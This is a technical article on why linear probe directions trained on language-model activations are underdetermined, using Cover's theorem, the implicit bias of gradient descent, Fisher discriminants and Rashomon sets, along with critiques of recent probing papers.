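# Underdetermination of linear probe directions in high-dimensional activations

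## What is a probe direction, and what does it mean to say that the data do not fix it?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal state to find out whether that state carries information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. They don't change the network itself. Training produces one weight for each number in the internal state. These d weights define a direction in d-dimensional space, so people speak of "the truth direction" or "the harm direction" of a network. In a space of several thousand dimensions, there are usually many directions that classify about equally well, some of them far apart, although these names assume there is only one.

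### From activations to a direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running sum, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Here, "activation" means the value of this sum after a given layer, which is a vector of d numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has d = 4,096.

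A probe also needs labelled examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. For example, a prompt about killing a Python process is safe, while one about killing a person is unsafe. Each prompt was run through the model, and its activations at one layer were averaged over the last eight tokens. This average gave one point x in the space, labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

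The probe gives every point a score:

w·x + b

Here w is the weight vector, w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight, and b is an offset. The probe predicts that the concept is present when the score is positive and absent when it is negative. The points with a score of zero form the separating hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The weight vector is perpendicular to this surface because, if x and x′ both lie on it, then w·x and w·x′ both equal −b, so w·(x − x′) = 0.

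Doubling w and b doubles every score but doesn't change which side of the decision surface any point is on. The length of w therefore doesn't affect the classification, and dividing w by its length gives the probe direction, a vector of length one. The score depends only on the activation's component along this direction, so moving the activation any distance in the d − 1 perpendicular dimensions leaves the score unchanged.

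### Three ways to get one

Most probes come from logistic regression. It looks for the w and b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where yᵢ is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the rest:

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when examples fall on the wrong side of the hyperplane, or only just on the right side. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

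The mean difference needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those of the examples without it, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation.

The Fisher discriminant starts from the mean difference and corrects it for how widely the examples of one class scatter. The within-class covariance S is a d × d matrix that records this scatter, and the direction is

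w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The correction can be large. Suppose there are two coordinates. The class means differ by 3 in the first and by 1 in the second, and the variance within each class is 9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, with no correlation. The mean difference, (3, 1), points mostly along the first coordinate, which is the noisier one. The Fisher discriminant, (3/9, 1/0.1) or about (0.33, 10), points almost entirely along the second. The angle between the two directions is about 70°.

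*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes when these recipes agree. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the Fisher discriminant's, and logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction. The mean difference also gives this direction if the scatter is equal in all directions. But real activations scatter very unequally, and data are limited. With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, so one has to alter it, usually by adding a constant to its diagonal. A very large constant gives the mean difference, while smaller constants give a range of other directions, and the researcher has to choose among them.

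### Scores and angles

Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the hyperplane, and it should be measured on examples not used in training. It depends on the offset b and on the mix of classes. On XSTest, for example, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 56% of the time. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. AUROC does not depend on b, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the two-coordinate example with Gaussian classes, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.78 and the Fisher discriminant has an AUROC of 0.99.

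The cosine similarity of two directions, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), measures how closely they align. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is well above what one would expect by chance, though in everyday space it would look like no relation. To see why, suppose we choose two random vectors of length one and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first component of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this derivation for text embeddings with 384 dimensions, where the typical size is 0.051. For d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, it is 1/64, or about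 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) adds the full distribution, in which more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 3/√d of zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost every pair of random directions therefore has a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, which means an angle within three degrees of a right angle.

This baseline only helps us judge whether two directions are unrelated. A cosine of 0.3 rules out chance, but the angle is still 73°, so the two directions are hardly interchangeable. The baseline also assumes that every direction is equally likely. If two probe directions both lie in the same hundred dimensions, for instance because the activations barely vary elsewhere, the typical chance cosine is 0.1.

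Cosines also depend on the units of the coordinates. Tsatsos, like many others, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before training. Converting the resulting probe back to the original coordinates means dividing each weight by the same standard deviation. This changes the probe's direction but leaves every score unchanged, so two cosines are comparable only if they come from the same coordinate system.

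In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one in the developer's system prompt and one from the user, and used all three recipes to train probes to predict which instruction the response would follow. The average absolute cosine across layers was 0.022 between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant (barely above chance), 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression. The three directions are perpendicular to three different hyperplanes, each of which separates the two groups of activations to some degree. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them as different perpendiculars to the same hyperplane, which cannot be right because a hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction.

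### Underdetermination

A probe direction is underdetermined when clearly different directions satisfy the data and the accuracy criterion about equally well. Two methods that give different directions are not evidence of underdetermination if one direction classifies much worse. When Sadeghi and Becker moved from an adjusted Fisher discriminant to the plain mean difference, the AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment fell from 0.96–0.98 to 0.60–0.89, so those two directions are not equally good. Among the conflict probes, the mean difference at its best layer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, against 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the Fisher discriminant. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant are closer in accuracy, so their cosine of about 0.3 is better evidence of underdetermination.

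Three separate things can leave a direction underdetermined, and they call for different remedies.

One reason is that there are too few examples. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and XSTest has 450 prompts, so the weights can change along thousands of dimensions without altering any training score. The penalty then determines which of these possible weights the probe learns. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the classes are separable and the penalty shrinks towards zero, a logistic probe tends towards the hyperplane with the widest margin between the classes, which in general has a different direction from Fisher's. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their logistic probe on 5,000 examples, which is still little more than one per weight, so scarcity may well explain part of the disagreement they found.

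A flat optimum is different because it persists even with unlimited data. If two coordinates are nearly copies of each other, the best probe weights them equally, but a probe that uses either one alone does almost as well, even though the two single-coordinate directions are perpendicular. When the classes lie three standard deviations apart and the copies differ by noise with a hundredth of the variance, the AUROC is 0.9828 for the best direction and 0.9826 for either of the others. The best direction is unique, but its advantage is too small to detect with a test set of ordinary size. How common such near-copies are in real activations, and how large they make the set of good separators, depends on the geometry of the data.

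The direction also depends on how a dataset turns a label such as "correct", "harmful" or "deceptive" into examples. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between right and wrong answers on three sets of questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology from the MMLU benchmark, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. In two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, every pair of these "correctness" directions had a cosine below 0.15 in absolute value. In Gemma-2-2B they partly aligned. These models have between about 1,500 and 2,300 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.15 would still be several times the chance level, but it is too low to treat the directions as the same.

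Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models represent different notions of a correct answer in independent subspaces. Their transfer results make this less certain. A direction from ARC-Challenge also picked out correct answers in related MMLU subjects, 6 to 20 percentage points better than the model's answer probabilities did, but it failed on TruthfulQA. If a direction nearly perpendicular to the biology direction can still find correct answers in neighbouring subjects, then a small cosine does not by itself show that the model represents two separate notions, since a flat optimum could also produce one. The failure on TruthfulQA is better evidence that the label means something different there.

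More data of the same kind would solve the problem only where it comes from having too few examples. With a flat optimum, more examples usefully make the training procedure return the same direction each time, but very different directions still score almost as well. With an ambiguous label, more examples from one dataset determine the direction for that dataset's version of the concept, and pooling several datasets determines a direction for a mixture whose proportions somebody chose. When Armstrong and colleagues doubled their training set from 50 questions to 100, accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed at 60.6% in Qwen and went from 67.8% to 65.6% in Gemma. They take this to mean that 50 examples are enough to estimate the direction. The result suggests that 50 are enough for the accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the direction moved, and an underdetermined direction can change a lot while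 accuracy barely changes.

### What people want a direction for

Whether it matters that the data do not fix the direction depends on how the probe is used. The most common use is detection, which means running the probe on new inputs and flagging those with high scores. A detector only has to score inputs well, so if two directions rank all the inputs it will meet in the same order, either one works and a flat optimum is harmless. On inputs unlike the training set, a detector can fail because weights that made no difference before start to affect the score, or because the label no longer means what the user has in mind. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on XSTest and tested them on a second benchmark, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

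Others want to change what the model does by steering it, which means adding a multiple of a direction w to the activations while the model runs. This changes x to x + a·w, where a sets the strength. The effect depends on how the later layers respond to a movement along w, not on the score. Labelled activations contain no direct information about that response, so two equally accurate directions may affect the model differently.

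The most demanding use is explanation, in which the direction is supposed to be the network's own representation of the concept. In a mild form of this use, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes as common practice, researchers interpret a probe's output as a measure of how strongly a layer represents the concept. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They train probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, treat the probe score as the strength of the model's internal concept representation, and trace which components of the network contribute to it. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the components that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next token cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the predicted token for any prompt. Palit and colleagues take this to separate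 the components that represent a concept from those that produce output. However, an equally accurate probe with a different w would have given them a different score to trace, and possibly different components. Their directions also depend partly on their procedure, because after training they remove from each concept's direction whatever it shares with those of the concepts before it in the list. This step makes the directions perpendicular by construction, so the near-zero cosines they report afterwards cannot support their claim that the model itself keeps the four concepts apart.

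Even if the data fully determined a probe direction, using it to explain the network would still be a problem, because "the direction of the concept" is ambiguous. It can mean the direction that best detects the concept or the direction along which activations shift when the concept is present. In the Gaussian case, these are the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference, respectively. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector with which a network represents a feature and the vector with which a probe recovers it can be almost perpendicular, unless both are required to have lengths near 1.

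Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, draws on philosophical theories of representation to set out three conditions for the stronger claim that a pattern of activation represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information to succeed at its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the feature. A successful probe is evidence for only the first condition. Testing the other two requires interventions. Removing the information should reduce performance, and pushing a mistaken activation towards the correct label should improve it.

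## Why can very different hyperplanes separate the same activations?

A probe direction is underdetermined when there are too few examples or when the optimum is flat, and in both cases one can calculate by how much. Even with unlimited data, one can rotate the direction by more than 80° toward dimensions in which activations hardly vary, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

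Take n activations in d dimensions and label each one by tossing a coin. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and a theorem that usually goes by the name of Cover (1965) gives the number of them that some hyperplane separates perfectly. The only assumption is that the points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points scattered at random almost always satisfy this. For hyperplanes through the origin the number is

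C(n, d) = 2 [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a hyperplane separates the first n points under a given labelling, the next point falls on one side of it, so at least one label for that point keeps the set separable. Both labels do if a separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift can then put the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d−1) of the labellings. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum above.

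If n is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. The offset b acts as one more weight, so this holds up to n = d + 1 for probes with an offset. (In the plane, a line can separate three points under any labelling unless the points are collinear, but it cannot do this for four.) Activations in Llama-2-13B, for example, have 5,120 dimensions, so a probe trained on 400 of them can reach 100% training accuracy whether the labels mark true statements or come from coin tosses.

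The share of labellings that are separable declines only slowly at first once n passes d. It is still half at n = 2d, which Cover calls the capacity. Cover (1964) showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that in high dimensions the share drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this point. For a probe with an offset on Llama-3.1-8B, the capacity is 8,194. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used 5,000 training examples, so far below the capacity that practically any labelling of them would be separable. When they shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. Such a control has to use held-out examples, because a probe could fit even shuffled labels perfectly on its training examples.

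If one hyperplane separates the training set, many others do as well. If the training activations are the rows of an n × d matrix X, a probe with weights w gives them the scores Xw, before the offset. Adding a vector v to w changes none of these scores if Xv = 0, that is, if v is perpendicular to every training activation. The vectors with this property form a space of at least d − n dimensions. With 400 examples in 5,120 dimensions, the weights can vary in at least 4,720 dimensions without changing the training scores.

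Adding a vector perpendicular to every training activation leaves a probe's training scores unchanged, however long that vector is. Let w₀ be a separating weight vector that is a combination of the training activations, and let v be a perpendicular vector of this kind, ten times as long as w₀. The probes w₀ + v and w₀ − v give every training example the same score, but they point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of (1 − 100)/(1 + 100) ≈ −0.98. Even more weight vectors are possible if the probes only have to classify the examples correctly, without giving them identical scores.

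The two probes disagree on a new activation if its component along v is large enough. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training set puts it in one class and another puts it in the other. With 400 examples in 5,120 dimensions, every new activation in general position is ambiguous, because the 401 points together are separable under any labelling. Adding examples reduces ambiguity slowly. For random labels, Cover's formula shows that the probability of ambiguity approaches 1/(β − 1) as d grows, where β is the number of examples per dimension and is greater than 2. With three examples per dimension, half of new points are ambiguous. With ten per dimension, or 51,200 examples in a model of this width, one in nine are.

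Real probes do far better than that on a few hundred examples. Cover mentioned two reasons but left them out of his analysis. Real patterns cluster by category, and training procedures tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. High accuracy on held-out examples therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data, since other hyperplanes that classify every training example correctly would get the same held-out examples wrong.

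Activations may also fail to be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that real data usually do, because they concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They prove that if n points span only r dimensions and are otherwise in general position, the number of separable labellings is C(n, r), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. If the 400 activations spanned only 100 of the 5,120 dimensions, the capacity would be about 200 points and almost no random labelling of all 400 would be separable, so a perfect fit would be evidence that the activations carry the label. But the direction would be even less determined, with 5,020 free dimensions instead of 4,720.

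### How training arrives at one direction

Although many directions fit the training data, a training program returns only one. When the loss includes the penalty λ‖w‖², any component of w perpendicular to all training activations increases the penalty without changing any training score, so the best solution has no such component. The probe therefore has zero weight in all 4,720 free dimensions because of the penalty, not because of any evidence in the labels.

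Within the span of the training activations, the strength of the penalty also matters. Under a very strong penalty the weights are close to zero, and the probe predicts almost the same probability for every example. The best offset makes this probability equal to the share of examples with the concept, n₁/n. The derivative of the logistic loss weights each example by the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label, which is n₀/n for examples with the concept and n₁/n for the rest. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

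w ≈ (n₀n₁ / 2λn) (μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the mean difference multiplied by a small number. The calculation assumes that the penalty does not apply to b. If it does, b also shrinks to zero, and w tends towards n₁μ₁ − n₀μ₀. When the classes differ in size, as in XSTest, that vector also contains part of the average activation, which is unrelated to safety.

If the training set is separable, the direction tends towards the one with the widest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. The unpenalized logistic loss has no minimum in this case, because doubling the weights and offset of a perfect separator lowers every term. An example whose score is m on the correct side contributes about exp(−m). Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2. After the weights and offset have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. The examples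 nearest to the hyperplane therefore come to dominate the loss and determine the direction. The mean difference, by contrast, counts all examples of a class equally, however far they are from the boundary.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, credit earlier work by Rosset and colleagues (2004) with the result for a vanishing penalty. They prove that plain gradient descent without any penalty has the same limit, from any starting point. After t steps,

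w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector and, for almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The direction converges extremely slowly, because its distance from the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. To halve it one has to square the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a million million. Meanwhile the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. A training curve can therefore look flat long before the direction has settled.

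The initial weights can also affect the probe's direction, for the same reason. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training activations to w, so any component of the initial weights perpendicular to all of those activations stays unchanged. It becomes negligible only because the rest of w grows, and that growth is slow (logarithmic). If a probe starts from random weights and stops after a few thousand steps, its direction may still depend noticeably on those weights.

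The limit also depends on choices that papers often leave out. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, change the limit. Penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights leads to a direction that maximizes a differently defined margin. If the program treats b as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the result maximizes the margin in the enlarged space, and the corresponding hyperplane generally doesn't maximize the margin in the original space.

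The adjusted Fisher discriminant has similar problems when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as the constant added to the covariance goes to zero, the direction approaches the part of the mean difference perpendicular to all the deviations of training examples from their class means. It does not approach the true Fisher discriminant. All training examples of one class have the same score along this direction, so the classes appear perfectly separated. New examples deviate from their class means in new ways, so their scores vary within each class.

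The effect of a given constant also depends on the model. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker used and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. In the Llama model, a constant of 1 is about a hundred times the variance, which brings the direction close to the mean difference. In the Gemma model, it is less than a thousandth of the variance, so the covariance adjustment is nearly as strong as it can be.

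### A flat optimum with unlimited data

Now suppose that examples are unlimited, so that we know the mean difference Δμ and the within-class covariance Σ exactly, and that both classes are Gaussian with this covariance. The scores of the two classes are then also Gaussian. Their means differ by wᵀΔμ, and each has variance wᵀΣw. The distance between the means in standard deviations is

d′(w) = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw)

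(d′, "d-prime", is a standard measure of separation and has nothing to do with the dimension d.) To get the AUROC, draw one example from each class and subtract the scores. The difference has mean wᵀΔμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d′(w)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

How much does a direction lose if it differs from the best one? Write the Fisher discriminant as w\* = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is the same as Δμ = Σw\*. Substituting this into the numerator, and then multiplying and dividing by √(w\*ᵀΣw\*), gives

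d′(w) = √(w\*ᵀΣw\*) · [wᵀΣw\* / (√(wᵀΣw) √(w\*ᵀΣw\*))]

The first factor does not depend on w. The factor in brackets is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between w and w\*, a cosine in which the covariance determines how much each dimension counts. Like any cosine it cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 when w = w\*, so the first factor is the largest possible d′. In short,

d′(w) = d′(w\*) · cos_Σ(w, w\*)

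Within either class, wᵀΣw\* is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the Mahalanobis cosine is their correlation. A probe therefore reaches 99% of the maximum d′ when its scores correlate at 0.99 with those of the Fisher discriminant, regardless of the Euclidean angle between the two directions. If the maximum d′ is 3, a correlation of 0.99 lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.982, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.972.

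The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions equally, whereas the Mahalanobis cosine is barely affected by those with little variance. A probe can therefore have large weights on low-variance dimensions, which greatly change its direction, and still produce almost the same scores. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have Δμ = (3, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the Fisher discriminant points along (1, 0), with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98305. The direction (1, 10) is 84° away from it (a cosine of 0.10), but its scores have variance 1² · 1 + 10² · 0.0001 = 1.01, so d′ falls only to 2.985 and the AUROC to 0.98260.

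The direction (1, −10) does equally well. Its cosine with (1, 10) is −0.98, while their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98: two almost opposite vectors produce almost identical scores. There is a limit to this. With weights of (1, 100), the second coordinate adds as much variance as the first, and the AUROC drops to 0.933. (The pair of near-identical coordinates described earlier is an example of the same effect, since the difference between two near-copies is a low-variance dimension.)

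Two dimensions allow only one such turn. With a thousand more coordinates that behave like the second one, there are a thousand directions that each put a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 10 on a different added coordinate. Each direction has an AUROC of 0.98260, and the cosine between any two is 1/101, or about 0.01. High-dimensional activations can therefore have many good probes that are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the best one.

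In the two-coordinate example, unlimited data would single out (1, 0), which has the highest AUROC and is also the mean difference, but getting close to it can take a great many examples. For unpenalized logistic regression with classes of equal size, standard large-sample theory gives the fitted second weight a typical error of about 450/√n, where n is the number of examples. The best first weight is only 3. With 1,000 examples, the error is about 14, and the cosine between the fitted direction and the best one is typically around 0.2. Raising the cosine to about 0.9 takes 100,000 examples, and the AUROC barely changes as it rises.

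The best direction is sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose the second coordinate of Δμ is 0.01 instead of 0. This shift is 300 times smaller than the one in the first coordinate, but it equals a full standard deviation of the second coordinate, so the Fisher discriminant moves from (1, 0) to (3, 100), which is 88° away. The AUROC of the best probe rises from 0.983 to 0.987. A slightly different choice of training examples could easily change Δμ by this much. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian and the two classes may have different covariances, so how closely the Mahalanobis cosine tracks performance in language models has to be tested empirically.

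### The set of near-optimal probes

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone trained probes on language models. Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) quotes his observation that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate, and compares this to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal models fit the same observed data. In earlier work, D'Amour and colleagues had called the problem underspecification. They retrained image classifiers, language models and medical risk predictors, usually changing only the random initial weights. The retrained versions had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. On "stress tests", such as pixelated images or a different type of camera,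 their results varied much more, sometimes by a factor of ten.

The two-coordinate example shows the same effect on a small scale. If the standard deviation of the second coordinate rises from 0.01 to 1 on new inputs and nothing else changes, the AUROC of (1, 0) stays at 0.983, while that of (1, 10) falls from 0.983 to 0.584. No test set drawn from the original distribution would have revealed this drop.

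For a neural network, nobody can list all the near-optimal models. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose average training loss is at most some threshold, and they point out that computing it is intractable unless the model is linear and the loss is the squared error. Linear probes can meet both conditions. Fitting a probe to labels of +1 and −1 by least squares gives the direction of the Fisher discriminant whenever the within-class covariance has an inverse. If ŵ is the least-squares solution and we tolerate an additional loss of ε, the near-optimal probes are exactly those with

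(w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ) ≤ ε

where A = XᵀX/n, with the offset included as an extra coordinate.

This set is an ellipsoid around ŵ. For activations centred on zero, its half-length along each principal axis of the data is √ε divided by the standard deviation of the activations along that axis. If the activations vary a hundredth as much along one axis as along another, the weights can change a hundred times as much along it. Where the training activations do not vary, the half-length is infinite. The free dimensions that come from having too few examples are therefore the extreme case of a flat optimum, although they have a different cause and more examples may remove them. The logistic loss has no exact formula of this kind, but near its minimum the set is still approximately an ellipsoid, whose shape depends most on the examples close to the hyperplane.

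Linear probes are also easier to compare than networks. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, for instance because one has the same neurons in another order. With linear probes, two different directions always rank some pair of activations differently, even if no such pair occurs in the data. A low cosine is thus a real difference between two probes, and the ellipsoid indicates where it will appear. For a given activation x, again with the extra coordinate, Laberge and colleagues have a formula for the range of scores across all near-optimal probes:

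x·ŵ ± √ε · √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Near-optimal probes all put x in the same class if the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, and they disagree if it includes zero. When they disagree, x is ambiguous in much the same sense as Cover's, except that the probes may have slightly more than the minimum loss, rather than having to classify every training example correctly. The second square root is large when x differs from the training data along a dimension in which the data hardly varied.

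Laberge and colleagues propose making only those statements on which all near-optimal models agree. In one test, they predicted house prices from 15 features, after removing features that correlated strongly with others because they suspected these would increase disagreement. Among models whose additional error they regarded as negligible, predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, and the models disagreed on whether its lack of a garage lowered the price. A probe on a language model has thousands of correlated coordinates, and we can't remove them if we want a direction in the full space. If we made only statements on which all near-optimal probes agree, we could often still say which class an ordinary activation belongs to, but seldom whether a particular coordinate has a positive or negative weight.

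Breiman suggested averaging many near-optimal models. This works well for linear probes in the sense that the average of several near-optimal probes is always near-optimal too, because the ellipsoid is convex. The average of the thousand nearly perpendicular probes described above has a cosine of 0.95 with the Fisher discriminant. D'Amour objects that averaging reduces the variation but doesn't determine which model is right, just as averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the true effect. He proposes stating what else a model has to do and testing for it. In the two-coordinate example, requiring an AUROC of at least 0.98 even when the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 would rule out every direction more than about 15° from (1, 0).

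## How much does a probe direction change with the seed, the penalty or the sample?

When a probe is retrained on mostly the same examples, the new direction typically has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the old one, while the AUROC changes by about 0.01. The mean-difference direction changes far less. Changing only the random seed often has no effect, because the most common training problem has a single solution.

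### How a seed can affect a probe

Logistic regression with the penalty λ‖w‖² has exactly one best w. If there were two, the probe halfway between them would have a lower loss than either, since the logistic loss is convex and the squared penalty is strictly convex. A solver run to convergence therefore returns the same direction from any starting weights. A seed can still change the direction by changing the training set, for instance if it determines which examples go into the training split or which are discarded to balance the classes. It can also change the direction through the starting weights if training stops early or there is no penalty.

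Plain gradient descent doesn't change the part of the random initial weights that is perpendicular to all training activations. The longer this part is compared with what training adds, the more the probe direction depends on the seed. A linear layer in PyTorch starts with a random weight vector of length about 0.58, whatever the dimension. Suppose there are far fewer examples than dimensions, so that nearly all of this initial vector is perpendicular to the activations, and training adds a vector of length L. Two runs with different seeds add roughly the same vector to nearly perpendicular initial vectors, so the cosine between the results is about L²/(L² + 0.33). This is 0.5 for L = 0.58 and 0.92 for L = 2.

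Weight decay removes the random component slowly. It multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. PyTorch's AdamW optimizer defaults to η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, so 90% of the random component remains after 10,000 steps.

Adam, the same optimizer without the decay, divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size in that coordinate. The gradient is a combination of training activations, but the rescaled step generally isn't, so Adam changes the perpendicular component. The final weights still depend on the random start, because the gradient depends on w only through the training scores. If the starting weights of two Adam runs differ only by a vector perpendicular to all training activations, the runs take identical steps and still differ by that vector at the end.

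Few studies appear to hold the examples fixed, change only the seed and report the cosine between the resulting directions. In one online discussion, a researcher whose refusal probes converged to different directions under different seeds blamed the dataset, which had only about 120 examples. That is plausible, because so few examples leave thousands of dimensions unconstrained. But if the probes were logistic regressions with a penalty, trained to convergence, the starting weights wouldn't matter just because the dataset was small.

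Most seed checks report accuracy rather than how much the direction changes. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which probes language models for syntax, reports accuracy for three training seeds in seven models, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.064. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all three seeds gave an accuracy of exactly 0.625, but three quite different directions could also produce identical accuracies. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples, so a single example would change the accuracy by about two percentage points.

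*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares three seeds in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC on questions from the MMLU benchmark stayed between 0.9944 and 0.9987. The paper correctly concludes that the separability is stable across seeds, but similar AUROCs don't show whether the three runs found the same direction.

Seeds matter more for probes trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) makes two versions of a statement, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and fits w and b so that the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. This loss is not convex. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because reversing the signs of w and b swaps the two probabilities and gives an equally good solution. The starting weights therefore determine at least which of the two opposite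 directions training finds.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models and averaged the results over ten training runs. They describe the study as an analysis of CCS's stability, but they test whether the scores remain coherent when a statement is negated or reworded. In the larger models, their two measures of coherence differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on average between negated and reworded pairs, but by 0.274 and 0.322 when they replaced "not" with a meaningless "ttt". This supports their claim that the probes respond to negation and not just to an extra word. It doesn't show that the direction is stable, because an average over ten runs doesn't show how far apart the ten directions were.

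### The penalty

Changing the penalty can change the direction considerably while barely affecting accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports this for a logistic probe for truth. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 when the parameter C, which is larger for weaker penalties, was set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and infinity, but the features with the largest weights depended strongly on C. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, few of which are active at once. Because the paper attributes behaviour to particular features, it excludes the logistic probe from its main evaluation.

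The paper instead uses a truth direction from Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose method regresses the activations on two labels, one for truth and one for whether the statement contains a negation. Regressing the activations on the labels, rather than the labels on the activations, measures how the average activation shifts with truth, so this direction is closely related to the mean difference. It is reproducible because the method has no penalty or other setting to tune, but the data still don't rule out the various logistic directions.

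*Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied C from 0.001 to 10 for a probe that detects hallucinations. The AUROC changed by at most 0.8%, and the paper calls the hallucination direction "a robust linear feature". But a stable AUROC isn't enough to show that the direction is stable. Suppose the classes are Gaussian and the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.90. The scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.892 then correlate at 0.97 with the best probe's scores, yet the directions of two such probes can be more than 80° apart if the difference lies in dimensions with little variance.

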